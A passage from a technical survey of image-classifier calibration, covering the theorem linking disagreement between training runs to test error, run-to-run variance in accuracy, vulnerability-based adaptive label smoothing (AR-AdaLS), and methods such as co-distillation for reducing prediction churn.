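Temperature scaling barely reduced the difference, which makes sense because it applies one correction to every image and cannot lower the confidence of one group relative to another with the same scores. Xiong and colleagues show with an example how a standard evaluation can miss the problem. A network assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every image and is right on 50% of the images in sparse regions and 90% of the images in crowded ones. If the two groups are equally large, its overall accuracy is 70% and its ECE is zero, although its confidence is 20 points too high in sparse regions and 20 points too low in crowded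 ones.

They also built a correction that uses proximity, and its success is further evidence that proximity carries information beyond the confidence. On iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs with many rare classes, a ResNet-50 had an ECE of 2.03% after temperature scaling, and adding the proximity correction reduced it to 0.70%.

The 504 networks also include more recent designs than the convolutional ones in the ten-group experiment. Among the more accurate networks, transformers tended to have a larger bias than convolutional networks, and the bias generally grew with accuracy.

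Carlini and colleagues found that easily attacked images tend to be outliers, and Xiong and colleagues found that networks are overconfident in sparse regions. These findings do not establish that networks are overconfident on easily attacked images, because two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only when they are strong. If an image's distance to the nearest successful attack has a correlation of 0.6 with being typical, and being typical has a correlation of 0.6 with good calibration, the correlation between distance and good calibration can still lie anywhere between −0.28 and 1. The two studies also define an outlier differently. Proximity depends on distances between the network's internal features, while an attack searches for the smallest change in pixels.

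Less overfitting may not explain why networks are well calibrated on the most easily attacked ImageNet images. Xiong and colleagues report that accuracy on low-proximity images was 31.67 percentage points higher in the training set than in the validation set, compared with only 0.6 points for high-proximity images. Networks can therefore overfit heavily in the sparse regions of ImageNet, even if they overfit little on average. If the most easily attacked images come mainly from these regions, the explanation is probably wrong. It may be right if they come from crowded regions where two similar classes meet, but then the images that are easiest to attack are not the ones on which the networks are most overconfident.

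## How calibration sets the amount of disagreement between training runs

Two networks that each misclassify 10% of the test images can disagree on anything from 0% to 20% of them, depending on how many of their mistakes coincide. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal reported in 2020 that networks trained on separate samples of data disagree at a rate about equal to their test error, which is near the middle of this range. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found almost the same equality between networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. They proved that it follows from a form of calibration that applies to a whole collection of training runs, not to the confidence of any one network.

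### The disagreement theorem

Suppose we train the same network a very large number of times. The vote share of a class on an image is the fraction of runs that predict that class. The votes are calibrated if vote shares match actual frequencies for every class. For example, among all images that 30% of the runs call a cat, 30% are cats. A theorem shows that if the votes are calibrated, the average rate at which two runs disagree equals the average test error of a single run.

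The proof is short for two classes, A and B. Take all the images on which a share $q$ of the runs vote for A. Two independent runs disagree if the first votes A and the second B, or the reverse, which happens with probability $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$. To find the error rate, use the calibration of the votes. A fraction $q$ of these images belong to A, and a run gets each of them wrong with probability $1-q$. The other $1-q$ belong to B, and a run gets each of them wrong with probability $q$. The error rate is therefore also $q(1-q) + (1-q)q$. Every image belongs to one such group, so averaging over the groups gives

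$$\text{disagreement rate} = \text{error rate} = \mathbb{E}\left[2q(1-q)\right]$$

For $q = 0.7$, both rates are 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Out of 100 such images, 70 belong to A and 30 to B. A run is wrong on 30% of the first kind and 70% of the second, which makes 21 + 21 = 42 expected errors. (The majority of the runs always votes A, and is wrong on only 30.)

The equality holds only on average across the group. Two runs disagree on each image with probability 0.42, but a run errs with probability 0.3 if the image belongs to A and 0.7 if it belongs to B. Nakkiran and Bansal found many images with more disagreement than error and many with less. This contradicts a simpler explanation they had considered, in which every run is right on the easy images and guesses at random on the hard ones, because disagreement and error would then be equal on every image. The images with more disagreement and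 those with less balance when votes are calibrated, because the correct label then has the same distribution within a group as the vote of one more run. Comparing a run with the label therefore gives the same result, on average, as comparing it with another run.

With more than two classes, both rates equal the average of $\sum_k q_k(1-q_k)$, where $q_k$ is the vote share of class $k$. For example, vote shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a sum of 0.46.

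If the votes are overconfident, the error rate exceeds the disagreement rate. For example, if only 60% of the images with $q = 0.7$ belong to A, the disagreement rate is still 0.42, because it does not depend on the labels, but the error rate rises to 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46. Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates differ by at most a measure of the votes' miscalibration, which resembles the ECE but covers every class instead of only the top one.

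### How closely real networks follow it

To test the theorem, Jiang and colleagues trained 100 copies of ResNet-18 on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in each of four settings.

| What differs between runs | Test error | Disagreement | Difference | Miscalibration of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.012 | 0.044 |
| Training images only | 0.341 | 0.354 | 0.013 | 0.049 |
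| Starting weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.030 | 0.098 |
| Order of the images only | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.033 | 0.101 |

Runs on the same data disagree about 10% less often than they err, and their votes are roughly twice as miscalibrated as those of runs on separate data. The theorem's limit is loose, since the actual differences between disagreement and error are about a third of it or less. Disagreement also approximately equaled error on CIFAR-100, and with only 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, where the networks were wrong on 50% to 60% of the test images. In both cases the error of runs on the same data stayed within about 30% of their disagreement rate.

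Training is extremely sensitive to its starting point, even when runs see the same images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, multiplied a single weight by 1.001 before training and left everything else the same. After 128 passes through the training data, the predictions of the altered and original networks disagreed on 5.14% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

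The remaining shortfall in disagreement probably comes from mistakes that all runs share. If a misleading training image pushes every run toward the same wrong answer, the mistake adds to the error but not to the disagreement. Calibrated votes rule out such unanimous mistakes, because a class that every run votes for would have to be correct every time.

Training runs sometimes all make the same mistake. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on medical images, 50 for each combination of dataset and architecture. Each network started from the same pretrained weights, apart from a randomly initialized last layer. In every dataset, all 50 runs gave the same wrong diagnosis for some images. A hospital could not detect these errors by comparing several models, because the models agree. The share of images on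 which at least one run disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2%, for one architecture on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds.

Lockfisch and colleagues also compared a small network with one almost four times its size. On retinal scans and breast ultrasounds, the larger network was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, and the share of images with a unanimous prediction rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points. On the other three datasets, accuracy and the share of unanimous predictions each changed by less than a point. Disagreement fell only where errors did, as one would expect from the theorem.

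### The need for labels

Kirsch and Gal object that it is circular to use the equality to measure a network's error without labels, by training it twice and counting the disagreements. The theorem requires calibrated votes on the data in question, and an engineer can only check calibration with labels, which would give the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper.

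Kirsch and Gal also argue that the theorem follows almost immediately from its definition of calibration. If the labels were drawn at random according to the vote shares $q_k$, a run's expected accuracy on an image would be $\sum_k q_k^2$, which is also the probability that two runs agree on it. The disagreement rate is therefore the error rate that the votes imply. Jiang and colleagues call the votes calibrated when actual and implied accuracy have the same distribution over the test data. The two accuracies then also have the same average, which is all that the theorem adds to the definition.

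A more serious problem is that calibration is worst where it matters most. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. On both test sets, calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The effect of difficulty discussed above may explain part of this, since runs disagree more on hard images.

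However, the difference between error and disagreement leveled off, and the error rate rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting accuracy on unfamiliar data, reports a similar result. The votes were poorly calibrated on ImageNet-R (artistic renderings of ImageNet classes) and even more so on RxRx1 (microscope images of cells). Yet ranking models by agreement closely matched ranking them by accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.979 on RxRx1. This is a weaker result than the equality, because a ranking can be right even when the disagreement rate is far from the error rate. Calibrated votes are sufficient for the equality but evidently not necessary, because overconfidence on some images and underconfidence on others can cancel in the average.

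In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) derive the equality between error and disagreement without assuming calibration. They compared the internal features of 20 networks trained on parts of CIFAR-10 and found that a few features were very common and many others were rare. Networks tended to learn the common features, and they made more confident predictions on images with few features. From this the researchers built a simplified model in which each image contains either a few common features or many rare ones, and each network learns features according to their frequency. In this model, error and disagreement are approximately equal for realistic frequencies. The model can also be used to construct datasets on which the equality fails, so the equality depends on the data as well as on how networks learn.

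The link extends from votes to probabilities, and partly to single images. In *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023) split the error on each test image into squared bias, which is the squared distance between the average predicted probabilities and the correct answer, and variance, which is the spread of the individual runs around that average. The two were nearly proportional on correctly classified images. A straight line on logarithmic scales explained between 97.7% and 99.6% of the variation for four networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Very small networks did not show this pattern. With votes instead of probabilities, the variance on an image equals its disagreement rate, and the squared bias equals twice its error rate minus its disagreement rate. The average squared bias then equals the average variance exactly when the average error rate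 equals the average disagreement rate.

The theorem makes no assumption about where the test images come from, so it also applies to the most easily attacked tenth of a test set, discussed in the previous section. If the votes are calibrated within each tenth, two runs will disagree on 30% of the images in a tenth with a 30% error rate, and on 1% in a tenth with a 1% error rate. The higher error rate may therefore fully explain the greater instability that Qin and colleagues found on easily attacked images. Comparing disagreement with error in each of the ten groups would test this, because only disagreement above the error rate would suggest an additional effect of being near the boundary. The comparison could be imprecise for the most easily attacked groups, given what Kirsch and Gal found about calibration where runs disagree.

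### Why test accuracy varies between runs

Calibrated votes also largely determine how much test accuracy changes from one run to the next. On an image with vote share $q$ for one of two classes, each run is right or wrong as if by the toss of a biased coin. The variance of this outcome is $q(1-q)$, whichever class is correct. The error rate over all images with this vote share is $2q(1-q)$, so the variance per image is, on average, half the error rate. If a run's errors on different images are independent, averaging over a test set of $n$ images divides the variance by $n$:

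$$\text{variance of the test error} \approx \frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}$$

With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test images, the variance between runs is 0.05 / 20,000 = 0.0000025, which is a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. Two runs of the same training program will therefore often differ by 0.2 points, so an improvement of this size in a single run is weak evidence that a new method is better than an old one.

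Jordan derived this formula and tested it on all 511 two-class problems that can be made by dividing the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups. The formula explained almost all of the differences in variance between the problems ($R^2 = 0.996$). The usual method, which treats every image as equally likely to be misclassified, was much less accurate and overestimated the variance. With $k > 2$ classes, calibration guarantees only that the variance is at least the error rate divided by $nk$.

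The formula requires independent errors, and Jordan found that networks make independent errors only after long training. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of four durations, measured in epochs (passes through the training data).

| Epochs | Standard deviation of test accuracy | Best run minus worst run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 1.87 points | 13.2 points |
| 4 | 0.56 points | 6.6 points |
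| 16 | 0.19 points | 1.7 points |
| 64 | 0.15 points | 1.4 points |

After 64 epochs, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Errors also appear independent for pairs of images. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. After 4 epochs, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of only 0.22 points, but the measured value was 0.56, so some of those networks really were better than others.

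After full training, the networks misclassify different images but are almost equally accurate, so a lucky seed helps little. Jordan split the test set into two halves and selected the best quarter of the runs on the first half. On the second half, these runs were only 0.02 points better than average. He estimates that the standard deviation of accuracy across all runs would be 0.033 points on unlimited test data from the same source, compared with 0.15 on the actual test set. For 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, his estimate was 0.034 points.

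This changes when the test images come from a different source. On three datasets that depict ImageNet classes in unfamiliar ways, the estimated standard deviation was between 0.18 and 0.26 points, with the highest value for sketches. Seeds that are equivalent on ordinary photographs therefore lead to different accuracy on sketches, and Jordan does not know why.

Even on ordinary test images, training setups that produce similar error can differ in their variance between runs. Jordan weakened the training in two ways, once by removing 80% of the training images and once by no longer flipping, shifting and partly masking them at random. Accuracy fell to about 87.5% in both cases, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without the random alterations as with fewer images. A large ensemble of the networks trained without alterations reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for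 an ensemble of those trained on fewer images. Both differences may arise because the runs with fewer images all learned from the same small set and so could have picked up the same errors, which don't vary between runs and remain after averaging.

In one small experiment, adversarial vulnerability varied far more between seeds than accuracy did. For *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST, differing only in the seed. For each of 100 test images, they used a program that tries to prove that no change up to a given size can alter the network's prediction. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At one size limit, the program succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. If each network's results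 on different images were independent, this standard deviation could be at most 5 points.

The differences were also consistent. When Le and Cao split the images into two halves, the networks with more certified images in one half had more in the other, with a correlation of about 0.96. On photographs of the Martian surface, the correlation was as low as 0.31 at some size limits. These results call for some caution because Le and Cao stopped training each network at a fixed test accuracy, which keeps the accuracies close together. The program also had only five minutes per image, so some of the networks may be harder to analyze rather than easier to attack. Still, the MNIST result is the opposite of Jordan's, since it shows that two seeds can give networks of the same accuracy, one of which is certifiably much more robust.

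### Calibrated votes and calibrated confidence

The theorem implies that a training method can reduce disagreement only by reducing the error rate, as long as the votes stay calibrated. If a method leaves the error rate at 5% but reduces the disagreement rate to 2%, the votes must be miscalibrated by at least 0.03 on the measure of Jiang and colleagues.

Majority voting is a simple example. If 70% of single runs vote for class A on certain images, the majority of five runs votes for A with probability 0.837. Two such groups of five disagree on 27% of the images, compared with 42% for two single runs. If A is correct on 70% of the images, the error rate falls only from 42% to 37%. Voting has made the predictions overconfident, since A gets 84% of the groups' votes but is correct on only 70% of the images.

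This matters only to someone who uses vote shares as probabilities. A user of one network usually sees that network's confidence, and the theorem does not limit how stable a network with calibrated confidence can be. Jordan's example of a stable model is a regularized linear model, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values and is trained with a penalty on large weights. The training problem has a single best solution, and every run converges to it. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy varied by less than 0.01 points between runs.

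Suppose a model of this kind gives class A a probability of 0.7 on 100 images, 70 of which belong to A. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated on these images. Every run predicts A for all of them, so the disagreement rate is zero, although the error rate is 30%. The votes are badly miscalibrated, because A has a vote share of 1 but is correct only 70% of the time. However, the votes are unnecessary here because the model's own probability is already calibrated.

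Kirsch and Gal note that a version of the theorem holds for a single network. If one drew classes at random according to the network's calibrated probabilities, two draws for the same image would differ as often as one draw was wrong. But in practice, engineers take the class with the highest probability, which can be the same in every run. An ordinary deep ensemble averages probabilities instead of counting votes, and in Kirsch and Gal's experiments this made it better calibrated.

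Neural networks can also agree closely without being accurate, at least in theory. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, measure disagreement as the average squared difference between the numbers that two models predict. They use an identity that connects this difference to the benefit of averaging. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two models, $\bar{f}$ is their average and MSE is the mean squared error, then

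$$D(f_1, f_2) = 2\left(\text{MSE}(f_1) + \text{MSE}(f_2) - 2\,\text{MSE}(\bar{f})\right)$$

For example, if the correct value is 1 and the models predict 0.8 and 0.6, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, and the squared error of their average is 0.09. The formula gives 2 × (0.20 − 0.18) = 0.04, which is the square of the difference between the predictions. If averaging two models hardly reduces the error, the models must nearly agree, however large the error is. The average of two networks of a given size is a network of twice that size, so Eaton and colleagues conclude that the best networks of a given size must nearly agree whenever doubling the size would barely reduce the error. Their proof assumes that training, including a search over architectures, comes close to the lowest possible error for that size, which ordinary training may not achieve.

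Calibration does not guarantee that models agree. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) describes how models trained on different plausible versions of the same dataset can be about equally accurate and calibrated overall but still give the same person different probabilities. Suppose a disease affects 90% of people with both of two symptoms, 50% with only one and 10% with neither, and the four combinations are equally common. A model that uses only the first symptom is calibrated if it gives 0.7 to people who have it and 0.3 to everyone else. The same is true of a model that uses only the second. A patient with just the first symptom gets 0.7 from one model and 0.3 from the other. The two models predict opposite diagnoses for everyone with exactly one symptom, which is half of the population.

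## Softening training labels according to vulnerability

Qin and colleagues tried to improve both calibration and stability by changing the training labels. In their ten-group experiment, predictions had generally been worst calibrated and least stable on easily attacked images, so they trained the network to make less confident predictions on these images in particular. Calibration improved a great deal, especially on corrupted photographs. The evidence that predictions also became more stable is much weaker.

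### Label smoothing

An ordinary training label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for such a label is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. This loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 1, so training keeps increasing the margin even on images the network already classifies correctly.

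Label smoothing removes this incentive. It takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes. With $Z$ classes and a smoothing strength of $\epsilon$, the label for class $k$ changes from $p_k$ to

$$\tilde{p}_k = (1-\epsilon)\,p_k + \frac{\epsilon}{Z}$$

With ten classes and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The loss is now lowest when the network's probabilities equal these numbers, which happens at a margin of $\ln(0.91/0.01) \approx 4.5$. A larger margin increases the loss. Qin and colleagues tried values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and 0.02 gave the best calibration on held-out images. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 6.2.

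Label smoothing applies the same $\epsilon$ to every image, however easy the image is to classify. Suppose a network is right on 99.9% of new images far from the decision boundary and on 60% of those near it. With ten classes, $\epsilon = 0.02$ gives the correct class a target of 0.982, which is slightly too low for the first group and much too high for the second.

### How AR-AdaLS sets the labels

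Qin and colleagues' method, Adversarial Robustness based Adaptive Label Smoothing (AR-AdaLS), gives each group of images its own smoothing strength and adjusts it during training. They first attack every training image and every validation image (images the network does not train on) and sort each set by adversarial distance. They then divide each set into ten equal groups, so that the most easily attacked tenth of the training images corresponds to the most easily attacked tenth of the validation images. All labels start at 1 for the correct class.

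After each epoch, they measure the average confidence and the accuracy on each validation group $r$, and move the label of the corresponding training group:

$$\tilde{p}_r \leftarrow \tilde{p}_r - \alpha\,(\text{conf}_r - \text{acc}_r), \qquad \epsilon_r = (1-\tilde{p}_r)\,\frac{Z}{Z-1}$$

Here $\tilde{p}_r$ is the label of the correct class and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The second formula converts the label back into a smoothing strength.

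With ten classes, $\alpha = 0.005$, and a validation group whose average confidence is 0.80 and accuracy is 0.60, the gap is 0.20, so the correct class's label falls by 0.005 × 0.20 = 0.001, from 1 to 0.999. The smoothing strength is 0.001 × 10/9 ≈ 0.0011, and each of the nine wrong classes gets about 0.0001. One step has very little effect, but if the gap stayed at 0.20 for all 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, the label would end at 0.80. In practice, softer labels lower the confidence, and the gap shrinks. The label stops changing when confidence and accuracy on the validation group are equal, and it rises again if the group becomes underconfident, though never above 1.

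On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues used a step size of $\alpha = 0.001$ for the first 60 epochs and 0.05 for the last 30. With a constant gap of 0.20, the label would fall by 0.012 in the first phase and by 0.30 in the second, so nearly all of the softening would come late in training.

The gap has to be measured on validation images. A network that has memorized its training images is almost always right about them, so it would look well calibrated there even if it were badly overconfident on new images.

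Memorization is also why confidence cannot replace adversarial distance in the ranking. By the end of training, the network gives nearly every training image a confidence close to 1, including outliers and wrongly labeled images, so sorting by confidence would hardly separate them from the rest. The distance to the boundary still varies, and it can be very small for a memorized outlier such as the dress labeled "shirt". Confidence does vary on validation images, but the method needs a ranking that works on both sets because it applies what it measures on the validation set to the training set.

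The training and validation groups match by rank rather than by distance from the decision boundary. If training pushes the boundary away from the training images, the most easily attacked tenth of them may lie farther from it than the most easily attacked tenth of the validation images. The method only requires the order to be roughly the same.

### Ranking once or during training

The ranking can come from a single attack on an ordinary network of the same design, before the real training starts. Qin and colleagues found this sufficient for most of their experiments. However, distances in the first network are only a substitute for distances in the network being trained, which has a different boundary. Repeating the attack on the network being trained gives an updated ranking. Qin and colleagues did this after 65 and 130 epochs for a wide residual network.

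On CIFAR-10, ranking the images even once can take about eight times as much computation as training the network. The attack takes up to 1,500 steps per image, and each step requires about as much computation as one training step on that image. Ranking the 50,000 training and validation images therefore takes up to 75 million steps, whereas training for 200 epochs on 45,000 images takes 9 million. The finished network is as fast as any other because making predictions doesn't require the attacks.

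### Effects on calibration

On uncorrupted test images, a wide residual network with ordinary training had an ECE of 2.49% on CIFAR-10 and 6.11% on CIFAR-100. AR-AdaLS, with the ranking updated during training, reduced these to 0.64% and 2.27%. Simpler methods did about as well. Temperature scaling reached 0.80% on CIFAR-10, and the 0.16-point difference from AR-AdaLS is too small to mean much. Mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels, had the best result on CIFAR-100, at 1.69%.

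AR-AdaLS has a larger advantage on corrupted images. The next table gives results for a smaller network, ResNet-29, on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over 19 kinds of corruption. Qin and colleagues ranked the images once. "Adaptive smoothing" is their method without the ranking. All images share one label strength, which the validation gap still adjusts.

| Training of a single network | ECE, mildest corruption | ECE, heaviest corruption | ECE, mean | Variance × 100, mean |
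|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.6% | 25.7% | 16.7% | 11.6 |
| Label smoothing | 4.5% | 17.5% | 10.1% | 8.41 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 4.1% | 16.5% | 9.6% | 8.25 |
| AR-AdaLS | 2.6% | 11.9% | 6.4% | 5.98 |

AR-AdaLS reduced the mean ECE by about 10 points, and ordinary label smoothing accounts for almost two thirds of this reduction. The difference between the last two rows, about 3 points, is due to the ranking. On ImageNet-C, AR-AdaLS reduced the mean ECE from over 10% to just under 7%, but an ensemble of five ordinary networks reached 4.2%.

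Qin and colleagues attribute the effect on corrupted images to giving the softest labels to easily attacked images, which tend to be outliers. The network therefore learns to be less confident about unusual inputs, including corrupted photographs. This explanation is plausible, but it does not require attacks. Ranking images by another measure of typicality, such as the agreement between separately trained networks, might work as well and could take less computation. Comparing the two rankings would show whether vulnerability itself matters or only difficulty.

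Temperature scaling also competes well with AR-AdaLS on some corrupted data. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, its ECE was 14.0%, compared with 14.2% for AR-AdaLS. Updating the ranking during training lowered AR-AdaLS's ECE to 13.2% but required several more rounds of attacks. At least on this dataset, treating images differently according to their vulnerability improved calibration little beyond what a single correction for all images achieves.

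### Combining softer labels with ensembles

Deep ensembles also improve calibration on corrupted images, which suggests combining them with AR-AdaLS. However, the obvious combination, averaging the probabilities of five networks trained with AR-AdaLS, is worse calibrated on mildly corrupted images than a single such network.

The reason is that averaging the networks' probabilities lowers confidence. Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, while another gives "cat" 0.4 and "dog" 0.6. Their average confidence is 0.65, but the ensemble predicts "cat" with a confidence of only 0.55. No network can give the ensemble's class a higher probability than its own preferred class, so the ensemble's confidence never exceeds the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever they disagree.

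An ensemble is usually more accurate than its members. If the members' average confidence over the test set equals their average accuracy, the ensemble's average confidence can be at most that accuracy. An ensemble that is more accurate than that must be underconfident. In *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, Wu and Gales (2021) prove the equivalent statement that if the members and the ensemble are all calibrated in this overall sense, the ensemble is no more accurate than its members are on average.

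Their experiments on CIFAR-100 agree with the proof. When they calibrated the members of an ensemble with temperature scaling, the ensemble was underconfident for every network design in their main test. The best temperature for the averaged prediction was always lower than the best temperature for the members. Applying a single temperature after averaging reduced the ECE from 11.55% to 2.19% for LeNet, a small early design, and from 3.22% to 1.82% for a wide residual network. For one larger network, the ensemble was already well calibrated and the ECE hardly changed.

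Qin and colleagues fix the problem during training. They train the five networks side by side, compute the confidence and accuracy of each validation group from the averaged probabilities, and give all five networks the same labels. If the average is calibrated, they leave the labels unchanged, even though each network on its own is still overconfident, because averaging removes the excess confidence.

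| Five networks, CIFAR-10-C | ECE, mildest corruption | ECE, heaviest corruption | ECE, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.5% | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Label smoothing | 2.8% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| AR-AdaLS, each network separately | 4.2% | 7.7% | 5.5% |
| AR-AdaLS, labels from the ensemble | 2.0% | 8.0% | 4.4% |

Setting the labels from the ensemble's predictions reduces the error on mildly corrupted images from 4.2% to 2.0%. But an ensemble of networks trained with ordinary label smoothing comes within 0.2 points of this method on average, without running any attacks. On ImageNet-C, the method's mean error is 4.0%, compared with 4.2% for an ensemble of ordinary networks, and the ordinary ensemble is better on the mildest corruption (2.8% against 3.4%). Correcting an existing ensemble by applying a temperature after averaging takes much less computation, although it may not work as well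 on corrupted data.

### Whether the predictions also become more stable

AR-AdaLS roughly halved the mean variance between runs on CIFAR-10-C. The decrease on ImageNet-C was smaller, from 7.11 to 5.91 in the units of the first table. Qin and colleagues conclude that their method improves stability as well as calibration.

But softening the probabilities lowers the variance by itself. Moving every probability 28% of the way to the uniform distribution would multiply the variance by 0.52, enough to account for the whole reduction on CIFAR-10-C. That much softening on every image would lower the average confidence by about 20 points. The actual decrease was probably nearer 10 points, since the ECE fell by that much, the accuracy barely changed, and the calibration errors were presumably almost all overconfidence.

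This does not rule out the explanation, because AR-AdaLS mainly softens the labels of easily attacked images, where most of the variance is. Suppose the less certain half of the images starts with an average confidence of 0.80. Moving the predictions for these images 28% of the way to a uniform distribution lowers their average confidence by about 20 points and the overall average by about 10. The published figures would therefore look much the same even if AR-AdaLS had not changed any predicted classes.

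Qin and colleagues do not report the disagreement rate, which would settle the question. They also do not report a gain in robust accuracy, and there is no particular reason to expect one, because the attacks are used only to sort the images and the network never trains on an attacked image. AR-AdaLS uses vulnerability to improve calibration, but it is unclear whether it also makes the network harder to attack.

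### Training that aims at disagreement

Other researchers have measured the disagreement rate directly, because when a company replaces a model with a retrained one, people may have to check the cases on which the two differ. Fixing the random seed does not eliminate the disagreement. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) repeatedly trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with the same starting weights and image order. On ordinary processors, the copies were identical. On graphics processors, tiny arithmetic differences grew during training, and the finished networks disagreed on 3.7% of the test images, compared with almost 8% when everything varied.

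In *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn*, Bahri and Jiang (2021) soften each image's label using the labels of its neighbors. They train a first network and find the $k$ training images whose scores are most similar to those of the given image. They then mix the image's own label with the average label of these neighbors and, as in ordinary label smoothing, with the uniform distribution. Suppose an image is labeled "cat" and its ten neighbors are seven cats and three dogs. An equal mixture of its own label and the neighbors' average label gives 0.85 for "cat" and 0.15 for "dog".

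Like AR-AdaLS, neighbor labels are softer for ambiguous images than for typical ones. They give the probability removed from the original label to the classes that the image could be confused with, whereas AR-AdaLS spreads it over all classes. Computing neighbor labels also requires no adversarial attacks.

Bahri and Jiang trained each method five times per dataset. The table gives the error and disagreement rates on SVHN (house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing).

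| Training | SVHN error | SVHN disagreement | Fashion-MNIST error | Fashion-MNIST disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.4% | 14.6% | 11.1% | 9.1% |
| Label smoothing | 12.7% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 7.2% |
| Neighbor labels | 11.0% | 11.0% | 11.1% | 6.9% |
| Mixup | 10.9% | 9.6% | 10.8% | 6.8% |
| Ensemble of five | 9.7% | 6.6% | 10.3% | 4.1% |

On SVHN, disagreement mostly falls along with the error rate, as it would if the votes were calibrated. On Fashion-MNIST, however, label smoothing reduced disagreement from 9.1% to 7.2% even though the error rate rose slightly. Softer labels can therefore make the predicted classes themselves more stable, so some of the lower variance with AR-AdaLS probably reflects a real gain in stability.

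The advantage of neighbor labels over ordinary smoothing is less certain. Bahri and Jiang chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the test images. They tried 180 combinations of settings for neighbor labels but only four settings for mixup. A larger search is more likely to find a setting that happens to suit those images.

They also chose much stronger softening than the 0.02 that gave Qin and colleagues the best calibration on CIFAR-10. For label smoothing on SVHN, they used 0.9, which leaves the correct class with a label of only 0.19. A network that matches such labels would be extremely underconfident, with a confidence of about 19% while being right 87% of the time. A temperature well below 1 could correct most of this.

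### Making networks agree with each other

Bhojanapalli and colleagues expected more confident predictions to reduce disagreement between networks, even though softer labels can also reduce it. They prove that two networks can predict different classes for an image only if their probabilities differ by more than the smaller of the two networks' gaps between their top two class probabilities. Widening these gaps or bringing the networks' probabilities closer together can therefore reduce disagreement. They tried to widen the gaps by adding a term to the loss that rewards predictions far from uniform.

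For the second, they used co-distillation, which trains two networks at the same time and adds a penalty to the loss for differences between their predictions. Their penalty is symmetric because it uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions, whereas an older version of co-distillation uses cross-entropy. They kept only one of the two networks, repeated the whole procedure, and measured the disagreement between the networks kept from separate repetitions.

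| Training | CIFAR-100 disagreement | CIFAR-100 ECE | ImageNet disagreement | ImageNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.8% | 15.2% | 15.2% | 3.7% |
| Reward for predictions far from uniform | 25.6% | 21.8% | 15.3% | 6.5% |
| Co-distillation, cross-entropy | 19.6% | 15.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Co-distillation, symmetric | 17.7% | 11.4% | 11.5% | 2.4% |

Raising the confidence reduced the disagreement only slightly, and only on CIFAR-100, and it made calibration much worse. Symmetric co-distillation reduced the disagreement and improved calibration. It also raised accuracy from 73.3% to 76.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 76.0% to 76.7% on ImageNet. It requires twice as much computation for training but no extra computation at prediction time.

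The two versions of co-distillation are almost equally stable on ImageNet, but the ECE of one is five times that of the other. Training networks to agree therefore does not necessarily make them well calibrated. Some of the difference in ECE may come from the scale of the logits, which temperature scaling could correct.

On CIFAR-100, symmetric co-distillation improved the calibration of each single network's confidence but made the votes of repeated runs overconfident. With ordinary training, the disagreement rate and the error rate were both about 26.8%, as the theorem on disagreement predicts for calibrated votes. With co-distillation, the error rate was 23.4% and the disagreement rate only 17.7%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues leave it to future work to develop methods that optimize disagreement and calibration together.

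A company that replaces an existing model has a slightly different aim, which is for the new model to agree with the old one. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, train the new network on a mixture of the true label and the old model's probabilities. If $g(x)$ is the list of probabilities from the old model and $y$ the true label as a list of ones and zeros, the new label is

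$$\lambda\,y + (1-\lambda)\,g(x)$$

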